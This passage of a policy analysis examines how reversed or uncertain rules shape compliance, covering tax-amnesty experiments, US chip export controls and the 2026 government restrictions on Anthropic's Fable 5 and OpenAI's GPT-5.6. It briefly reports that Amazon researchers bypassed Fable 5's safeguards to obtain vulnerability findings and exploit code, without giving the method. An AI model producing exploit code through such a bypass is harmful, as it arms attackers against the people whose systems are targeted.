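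Compensation should affect the lab's calculation in the same way as recoverable spending. If a company expects to get half its money back after a repeal, it prepares as long as p is above 0.56. But it has to believe that the government will pay. Nick Staunton, the editor of European Business Magazine, writes that Spain owes 27 investors about €2.29 billion, including interest and costs, and has paid virtually none of it. Creditors are pursuing the money abroad, and in July 2026 a US federal judge entered a judgment of $28.1 million for one group of wind investors, according to Mealey's *Judge Awards $28.1M Against Spain In ICSID Energy Award Case* (2026). Spain and the EU left the treaty in 2025. Their departure does not cancel existing awards, but Clyde & Co's *Spotlight on Investment Arbitration in Spain* (2025) finds serious doubt about whether the treaty can still protect energy investors.

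Broken promises of this kind also discourage later investors. In *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments* (2021), Lars Sendstad and colleagues studied EU support schemes from 2000 to 2017 and found that sudden, unexpected changes reduced further investment in the countries that made them, more for solar than for onshore wind. Some of these changes coincided with Europe's debt crisis, which also deterred investors, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the broken promises caused.

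### Tax amnesties

A waiver for labs that did not prepare for a rule is much like a tax amnesty, which forgives people who broke a rule and gives nothing to those who obeyed it. Leonard and Zeckhauser's *Amnesty, Enforcement and Tax Policy* warned that amnesties may anger honest taxpayers and lead people to expect more amnesties.

In *Amazing Grace*, Alm, McKee and Beck (1990) tested how a tax amnesty affects compliance among economics students. In each of 25 rounds, a student received an income, chose how much to declare, paid 30% of the declared amount in tax, and faced a small chance of an audit and a fine. The experimenters doubled the tax money and shared it equally among the group. Some groups received an amnesty after round 13. Fonseca and Myles report the average share of income each group declared in *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*.

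| Group | Rounds 1–13 | Rounds 14–25 |
|---|---|---|
| No amnesty | 53.2% | 58.5% |
| Surprise amnesty | 51.8% | 44.9% |
| Amnesty announced at the start and given | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Amnesty announced at the start but never given | 48.8% | 39.8% |
| Amnesty with a commitment that it would be the only one | 56.4% | 50.6% |
| Tougher enforcement, no amnesty | 51.7% | 55.3% |
| Surprise amnesty and tougher enforcement | 57.5% | 68.5% |

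Students declared about 7 points less after a surprise amnesty, while students without one declared about 5 points more. A commitment not to offer a second amnesty hardly helped. The group that heard about an amnesty but never got it had the lowest figure in the table, perhaps because some of them were still waiting for it. Small gaps between groups mean little here, because four of the groups played under identical conditions until round 13 and already differed by up to 6 points.

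The large rise in the last row suggests that a government can safely forgive past failures if it visibly tightens enforcement at the same time. For a lab regulator, that would mean excusing late preparation one time while hiring more inspectors.

Evidence from real taxpayers is more mixed. Gil, Holz and colleagues (2023), in *Toward an Understanding of Tax Amnesties*, worked with the tax authority of the Dominican Republic, which sent randomly chosen messages to debtors during an amnesty. The sample contained about 125,000 debtors who together owed $5.2 billion. One message told debtors that this was their last chance and that no such discounts would be offered again. They had some reason to doubt it, because the country had already held amnesties in 2001, 2007 and 2012. The message raised participation from 18% by about 1 percentage point over the whole sample, no more than a plain reminder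 did, but by about 5 points among the largest employers. It did not measurably raise average payments, while a warning about prison raised them by 25%.

The messages did not reduce the income tax that people paid over the next two years, though the estimates are imprecise. The experiment also compared messages within one amnesty, so it cannot show what would have happened without one. Sanchez Villalba's *On the effects of repeated tax amnesties* studies a province of Argentina that regularly used amnesties to raise revenue. The amnesties brought payments forward but left long-term revenue unchanged. So the students' loss of compliance does not always appear outside the laboratory, and one waiver will not necessarily ruin a rule.

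### When uncertainty makes companies more careful

Companies that cannot predict a rule may also prepare more, because a reversal can make rules stricter and a risk-averse company may pay to protect itself against the worst case. *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues* (Alm and Beck, 1990) concludes that amnesties can raise compliance if people expect tougher enforcement to follow.

Even a small fear of this kind matters in the lab's calculation. If one repeal in ten leads to a harsher rule that would cost an unprepared lab 300, and the original preparations also satisfy that rule, the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.64 and the lab keeps preparing through four repeals instead of two.

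This works only if the lab can guess what the harsher rule will require. If the new rule requires something different, the prepared lab has to pay the 300 as well, and the threshold goes back to 0.71. The safety framework and testing that California's SB 53 requires would not have helped Anthropic sort its users by nationality in June 2026. So officials who want the threat of stricter rules to encourage preparation have to say in advance what those rules would contain.

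Experiments show both effects. Fonseca and Myles describe one from 1992 in which students in groups of five either knew the tax rate, fine and chance of an audit, or faced two equally likely values for one of them that averaged to the known value. When the group got nothing back from its taxes, uncertainty raised compliance. Students declared 26% of their income when they knew everything, 37% when the fine or the tax rate was uncertain, and 48% when the audit rate was uncertain. When the group got its tax money back with a bonus, uncertainty lowered compliance. The share declared fell from 56% to 50% for an uncertain fine, 40% for an uncertain tax rate and 52% for an uncertain audit rate.

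One reading is that uncertainty about enforcement frightens people who see a rule purely as a burden into complying, but discourages people who see it as a joint project. Labs have reasons for both views, since each pays for its own tests but all benefit if no competitor's model causes a disaster that turns the public against the industry. Vague enforcement might therefore work on a lab that obeys only out of fear while making a lab that supports the rule less willing to comply.

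### From thousands of firms to a few labs

The evidence is strong enough to expect reversals to reduce preparation by AI companies, but the sizes of the effects in other industries will not carry over. A solar plant takes decades to earn back its cost, while a testing team may finish its job within a year, so a lab usually has less at stake in any single rule. But AI rules change much faster than energy subsidies did, so even a year is a long time to rely on one. BIS suspended its Affiliates Rule after 41 days, and the Commerce Secretary withdrew the controls on Anthropic after 18. Data centres are closer to the solar case, because a compute rule can strand expensive assets that take years to pay off.

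The investment studies also count spending of every kind. Unpredictable AI rules could slow data centre construction as well as the hiring of safety testers, and a regulator worried mainly about the speed of AI development might welcome the slower construction. Baker and colleagues' results do not show which kind of spending would fall further. The threshold calculation suggests that it would be spending on safeguards that only a rule requires, because a lab can expect a return on more compute whatever the government does.

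Some of these problems are easier to solve when there are few companies. Labs talk to officials directly and can learn why a rule changed, instead of only counting repeals, so a well-explained correction should damage their confidence less than an unexplained one. Three or four labs can also see whether the others are preparing for a rule, while thousands of exporters cannot. If the largest labs commit early, as in Acharya and colleagues' model, the government's promise becomes easier to keep. But a single lab matters far more than a single exporter does in Rodrik's model, and a lab that thinks it is behind has the most to gain from waiting.

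In the Dominican experiment, the largest employers responded most to the warnings about prison and the end of amnesties, possibly because they thought the authorities were more likely to pursue them. Frontier labs are in a similar position, since a regulator knows every company it covers by name. A lab would struggle to ignore a rule unnoticed, so it is more likely to comply only on paper. A regulator could look for this by asking each lab which safeguards it would keep paying for if the rule were repealed.

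## Chip export rules: repeated changes and the responses to them

The United States has changed its chip export rules many times since 2022, which makes them the best available test of how companies and governments respond to rules they cannot rely on. But a ban on selling chips to China pushes Chinese companies towards other suppliers even if the policy never changes, so a response to the ban can easily be mistaken for a response to the reversals.

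The controls began on October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by selling slower chips in China. BIS (2023) tightened the limits a year later to levels that covered those chips, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with them. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended the controls to more goods made abroad and added companies to the government's blacklist. Up to that point, companies could have correctly predicted that the rules would get a little stricter every year or so.

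Since January 2025 the government has made eight large changes, four of which tightened the rules and four of which loosened them.

| Date | Change | Direction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter | Mostly gone from the regulations since November 19, 2026 |
| April 2025 | The government halts H20 sales to China | Tighter | Over since July 2025 |
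| May 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser | Overtaken by the formal rescission |
| July 2025 | The government allows H20 sales again | Looser | Sales legal with a licence |
| September 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule | Tighter | On hold until January 10, 2027 |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule | Looser | Still suspended |
| January 2026 | BIS agrees to consider H200 sales to China | Looser | In force, with few deliveries |
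| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips | Tighter | In force, with comments open until January 19, 2027 |

Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards stricter controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That is probably right about the rules as a whole, but it does little to help a company plan a particular shipment. The H20, for example, was legal to export in March 2025, blocked in May and legal again in August.

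### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) five days before President Biden left office. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Eighteen close allies and partners could have bought chips fairly freely, and countries under a US arms embargo could have bought almost none. Everyone else could have imported small amounts, but large projects would have needed a licence or an operator that BIS had approved in advance. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a company from the United States or certain allied countries could have got one approval to build data centres around the world, while a company from elsewhere could have got approval only for specified locations. Jenner & Block's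 *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule was partly meant to stop China from getting around the existing controls. The rule also created an export category for model weights, but BIS has since abolished that category.

Nvidia spoke out against the rule, and so did several American partners. When BIS dropped it, the agency said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, according to the research firm Kharon. The diplomatic objection was reasonable. Poland, Switzerland and India were outside the favoured group, and a country that cannot count on American chips has a reason to consider Chinese ones.

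On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies that had used the almost four months of preparation time to apply for approvals or redesign their sales contracts had wasted their money, while those that had waited had spent nothing. In the same announcement, BIS tightened other rules by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking US export law.

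BIS also promised to replace the Diffusion Rule "in the future". It sent a rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Singapore. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a different part of the regulations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied in the meantime. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies were left to make "risk-based decisions".

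On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that exporters still needed the licence, more than a year after it had created doubt about the requirement. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) described this as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had caused. Before the guidance, a cautious exporter would have kept applying for licences, while a bolder one could have argued that it did not need them. Licence applications are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many sellers took the bolder view or how many chips they sold.

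### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia had designed the H20 for China to comply with American export rules, so it had few other customers for the chip when the government blocked sales to China in April 2025. The company had sold $4.6 billion worth in the ten weeks before the halt, and then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had agreed to buy. A customer outside China later bought about $650 million worth.

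Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge is the best measure of what a reversal costs a company, because most of it came from the government allowing a product and then suddenly forbidding it. If the United States had banned chips like the H20 from the start, Nvidia would still have lost the Chinese sales, but it would never have built the stock.

The US government changed course again about three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). At the end of July, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20, and in August they began discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s from August to October 2025, roughly 1% of what it had sold in the ten weeks before the halt.

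The pattern repeated with the H200, a much more powerful chip. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review and attached conditions on testing, volume and customer screening to each licence. The government also wanted a quarter of the revenue. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it collects this through a 25% tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China.

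A government that controls access to a market can demand a share of the sales, much as the publisher in the printing press example could push down the rent. Nvidia was in a stronger position this time because it could sell H200s elsewhere. If only China had wanted the chip, a 25% charge would have left the company with little choice.

US permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China led to few sales. In February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s there (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). By May the department had cleared about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer, and The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* estimated that Nvidia could sell up to about 750,000 under those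 limits. No chips had shipped, because Beijing had told the companies to hold back.

In July, Beijing prepared to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. That month, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports were still "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

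Kessler meanwhile pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, three people told The Information for its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia has a licence to sell the chips and customers who want them, but either government could stop the sales, so the company does not seem to be counting on them. Its forecast of $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter assumes no data-centre chip sales to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

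The company can afford to do this. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. It has also tried to change the rules. Barchart counts more than $12 million in federal lobbying disclosures on subjects that include chip exports and trade with China, about a quarter of one percent of the H20 charge. In Rodrik's account of trade reform, companies that invest in response to a reform then lobby to keep it. With export controls, the company that has invested most is powerful and wants looser rules, so it defends each loosening and opposes each tightening.

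### The Affiliates Rule

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule because a blacklisted company could buy American technology through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The rule extended the restrictions to any company in which blacklisted parties own at least 50%. Ten days later, on October 9, 2025, China announced wide export controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and much modern electronics. In November, each government suspended its measure for a year in exchange for the other doing the same (Squire Patton Boggs, 2025).

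Exporters first heard of the suspension when the Treasury Secretary mentioned it in a television interview on October 30. The White House followed two days later with one sentence in a fact sheet. ArentFox Schiff (2025), a law firm, noted that the news did not come from BIS, the agency that wrote the rule.

The United States may well have made a good bargain, since many American factories depend on Chinese rare earths. But Beijing learned that retaliating against a BIS rule can get the rule suspended within weeks. A company deciding whether to prepare for the next rule now has to consider whether it will work, whether officials will enforce it, and what China might offer for its removal. Each new threat from China also makes it more tempting for the United States to give up a rule.

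In November 2026 the United States and China extended their truce by only two months. China's Ministry of Commerce said it would keep its controls on 16 American organisations suspended from November 10, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Those controls and the Affiliates Rule could therefore both return around January 10, 2027. Two months is too short for an exporter to build a system for tracing who owns its customers, and the uncertainty makes starting one feel risky.

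### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent remote access to one in Malaysia. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that data centres could therefore serve customers to whom the chips could not legally be shipped. BIS argues that it is now aligning its rules on remote access with its rules on shipping.

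BIS still does not technically treat renting as an export, but it requires a licence to send chips to a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country with more compute than about 760 H200s can supply. The rule applies worldwide and continues to apply after the chips are sold. If an operator bought chips for German customers and later signs up a large Chinese one, the change of use can require a licence. BIS usually exempts foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of American parts, but not under this rule.

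The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone will divert them. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences for all five. A Malaysian operator learned in January 2025 that its chips would need a licence, in May 2025 that they would not, and in November 2026 that they would. Companies with an American headquarters or parent can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the sale. This gives American cloud companies in Malaysia an advantage over local ones, and a reason to support the rule.

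Operators that already serve large Chinese customers have until about February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS will take public comments until January 19, so operators will have to apply or drop the customers before they know whether BIS will change the rule in response. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about whether earlier data centres with Chinese remote customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. If BIS acted on them, it would be penalising companies for relying on its own published opinions.

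Chinese companies and their suppliers already had plenty of time to rush through orders before the remote access rule. BIS had known about the gap since 2009, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described the rule as long-awaited, and a bill to cover remote access had passed the House. This weakens one argument for acting without notice, which is that a public proposal would have given these companies months to rush. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often keep rules issued without notice for emergencies.

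The Megaspeed case helps explain why BIS finally acted. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, rents computing power in South-East Asia to Chinese companies, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The Treasury Secretary complained in November 2026 that Commerce had been late to restrict the sales. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If that is right, a company watching the case would conclude that enforcement depends partly on the state of trade talks.

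The rule is only about two weeks old, so it is too early to know how operators will respond. Besides applying for a licence, they can drop Chinese customers or keep each site below the threshold. Ten unconnected data centres that each rented 700 H200s to the same Chinese company would provide 7,000 chips without any site crossing the threshold. The company would have to use each site's chips separately, which is a serious drawback for training a large model but less of one for running existing models. The more an operator expects the rule to change again, the more attractive this compliance on paper is compared with leaving the Chinese market.

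### What the reversals caused

China's move away from American chips is the largest response to US policy, and steady controls would have caused much of it. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first controls. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips and that Alibaba's own chips have reached mass production. It puts China's share of Nvidia's sales at about 5%, down from more than 20% before the tighter controls. By August, James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that homemade chips had cornered the Chinese market. A permanent ban might have pushed Chinese companies towards Huawei even faster, because they would have had no hope of buying from Nvidia.

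The clearest sign that the reversals had an effect beyond that of the restrictions themselves is that sales did not recover when the United States allowed them. If access had been the only obstacle, Chinese companies would have bought as many H20s and H200s as they could once the chips became legal. They apparently wanted to, since they sought approval and had deals ready, but their government stopped them. A single company has little reason to buy an inferior domestic chip as insurance against the next American ban, because its orders alone cannot build a chip industry, but a government can make all companies buy domestic chips at once. American reversals gave Beijing a good argument for doing so. Its decision to let in a limited number of H200s as a temporary measure is what one would expect if it thought the supply might stop again.

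But Beijing had other reasons to hold back. It would want a domestic chip industry even if American supplies were secure. Refusing the H200 may also have been a bargaining tactic, since The Next Web expected China to use the May 2026 summit to ask for looser limits on chipmaking equipment. The evidence fits all three explanations, so distrust of American policy may have played only a small part.

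Smuggling comes mainly from the controls themselves rather than changes to them. However steady the rule is, a ban means that buyers in Shenzhen will pay more for a chip than it costs in Singapore. Legal H200 sales should narrow this price gap, while uncertain enforcement makes smuggling less risky. The rental business in South-East Asia similarly grew out of a loophole that had been in the rules from the beginning. BIS reversed course in November 2026 by closing the loophole, and the cost to operators will depend on how many licences it grants.

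Stockpiling should increase when companies expect a reversal, because a company that fears a ban will buy early. Tencent's president told investors in May 2025 that the company had a strong stockpile of chips from earlier purchases. The $4.6 billion of H20 sales just before the April halt probably included some stockpiling, but DeepSeek's success in January 2025 had also increased Chinese demand for chips, and sales figures don't show how much each contributed.

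The available numbers have other gaps. Nvidia's China sales figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the fall to 5% probably exaggerates how far those companies have stopped using Nvidia's products. When BIS restricted remote access, it did not estimate how much computing power Chinese companies were renting, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026), so there is no baseline for judging whether the rule works. The worldwide boom in AI spending makes it hard to see most of the financial damage to chipmakers. Measuring the effect of the reversals themselves would require monthly data on licence approvals, deliveries and Chinese inventories, and a comparison of buyers' behaviour after each change with their behaviour while the rules stayed the same.

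## Model release rules: from voluntary testing to a blocked model

BIS changed the chip rules often but published most of them, so exporters could at least read the current version. The federal government had no binding rule on releasing AI models between January 2025 and June 2026. Since then, officials have controlled the most important releases through letters to one company, a request to another and a framework they refuse to publish.

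### A reporting duty and its repeal

President Biden's executive order *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), issued in October, required companies that trained very large models to tell the government their training plans, how they protected the weights from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The requirement applied from 10^26 training operations, the threshold California later chose for SB 53. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies did not need permission to release a model.

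President Trump had campaigned against the order and repealed it in January 2025. The repeal changed little for the labs, whose duty under the order was mostly paperwork, but the government lost its main legal right to learn about a dangerous model before the public did. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials who dismissed the risks had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they would need, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Khan is not a neutral source, but the government had no procedure in place when it did decide to act.

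Labs kept submitting models for testing anyway. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all have agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test models for national security risks before release, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Anthropic says its testing work with the government began nearly two years before June 2026, while Biden was still president. The voluntary arrangement therefore survived the change of government that ended the mandatory one. It was easy to keep because it placed little burden on either side. The labs got expert testing and could still release a model whatever the testers found.

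### The order of June 2, 2026

The administration's attitude changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company shared it with only a few organisations. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump was due to sign a broad order on May 21 but delayed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. He signed a narrower version on June 2. The period of early government access had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*.

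Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. One clause states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

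Ten days later the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence. The order's text left room for this, although the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction of the order. The disclaimer says only that the order itself does not create a licensing system, and it covers only the section on the voluntary framework. Another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers, including those under export law, and a third denies companies any right to enforce the order in court. The government had therefore never promised labs free release, and a lab that read the disclaimer as such a promise could not have enforced it.

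### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a separate licence before it could provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere. The letter led Anthropic to turn both models off. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), but he threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

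The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

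Anthropic gave a very different account, saying on June 12 that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including several older and weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to keep that ability from attackers. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but CAISI's researchers also tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both versions were extremely strong.

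Officials gave different accounts of what would end the shutdown. Sacks's complaint implied that a fix would be enough. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security systems. Anthropic could act only on the first condition. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

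On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. He reserved the right to revise the list at any time and to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was back online the next day.

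In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, quick warnings about serious misuse, and computing power for official research. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of any standard process or proportionate remedy. Requiring Anthropic to install the filter within a week, for example, would have dealt with the reported flaw without cutting off every user.

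### Is answering a prompt an export?

An "is informed" letter can require a licence only for something that already counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis of Lutnick's letter novel and uncertain.

Lutnick cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to foreigners from every country. He also cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. The House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say this power requires. The BIS head said no other agency had reviewed the letter.

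A second difficulty is whether users receive controlled technology. A "deemed export" to a foreigner inside the United States happens only if the company "releases" such technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. But the Harvard essay points out that giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though programmers can, with much work, reconstruct the source code from it.

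Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a controlled item, such as cyberattack software. That would justify restricting dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted the whole model. Rozenshtein notes that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access. BIS still does not treat renting out computing power as an export.

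Commerce would have had a stronger case with a published control on the technology itself. The closest was the Diffusion Rule's export category for model weights, which BIS had stopped enforcing thirteen months earlier. That category would have helped only partly, because the weights never left Anthropic's servers. It could have covered foreign employees who handled the weights, but probably not customers typing questions. Still, with a published category, every lab would have known in advance that the government considered weights a controlled item, and labs with foreign researchers could have prepared.

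The courts may never decide whether Commerce's letter was lawful. On June 23 a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government in Washington, arguing that access to a model is not a release and that the models' outputs are protected informational material. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the government can argue that the case is moot. Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labeled a supply-chain risk, resolved this dispute by negotiation. If no court rules, Commerce can send the same kind of letter again, and the next lab to receive one still won't know whether it is lawful.

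### OpenAI launches on request

OpenAI began showing GPT-5.6 to officials about a month before its launch, and was working with them on the release before Commerce acted against Anthropic. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 companies. OpenAI agreed to the limit, although its own safety framework did not require it because the company had judged that the model fell short of its "critical" level of hacking ability.

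| | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form | Licence requirement, with a threat of criminal charges | Request |
| Who had access | No customers | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Broad access | July 1, after 18 days offline | July 9, 13 days after the limited launch |
| What the company changed | New filter and promises of closer cooperation | "Many changes", by Altman's account |

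OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the talks with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary as a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Officials gave the go-ahead on July 7. Other labs could reasonably conclude that early notice leads to gentler treatment, but that conclusion rests on only two cases, and the models differed. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 as better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks.

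### A framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework at the start of August, as the June order required, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued for it on September 1 (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31 (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). For the framework, it claimed exemptions covering classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The exemption for internal deliberations is an odd fit for a finished policy that companies are supposed to follow.

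Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have read the rules but most open-source developers have not. A small developer cannot prepare for a review without knowing what triggers one, and is less likely to have White House contacts who could tell it.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some of the testing must stay classified but argues that the rest need not. Export rules have long listed the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that trigger a licence, while officials keep their assessment methods secret. She asks what makes a model covered, what happens when the 30 days run out, how officials choose who gets early access, how a developer can appeal, and what the public will learn. In August about 100 organisations had early access under unpublished criteria. The administration had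 also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments.

Whether a lab can plan depends most on the answer to De Mooy's second question. A lab can put a release date in its contracts if the model goes ahead automatically when the 30-day review period ends, but it can only estimate the date if officials can extend the period without giving a reason.

### Speed against secrecy

The administration had a good argument for acting quickly. Anthropic had warned in April that a model of this kind was too risky to distribute widely. By June the public version was available to hundreds of millions of people, and a trusted partner had shown officials a way past its safeguards. A normal rule would have taken months, while an attacker could have used the flaw within hours. Secrecy also has a security rationale, because publishing test details could show attackers which abilities the government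 fears most. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and the Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

That argument justifies a fast temporary order, but it does not explain why officials gave no written reasons in the following 18 days or why the general standard was still secret in the autumn. A government can act first and explain within a week, and it can show classified evidence to a judge or a congressional committee.

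Critics worry that officials who decide in secret, one company at a time, can reward friends and punish enemies. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after contract talks broke down, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that dropping the company had been right. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks later it limited GPT-5.6, which weakens the theory that the whole policy was revenge. Officials may have been worried about both models and also less patient with a company they disliked.

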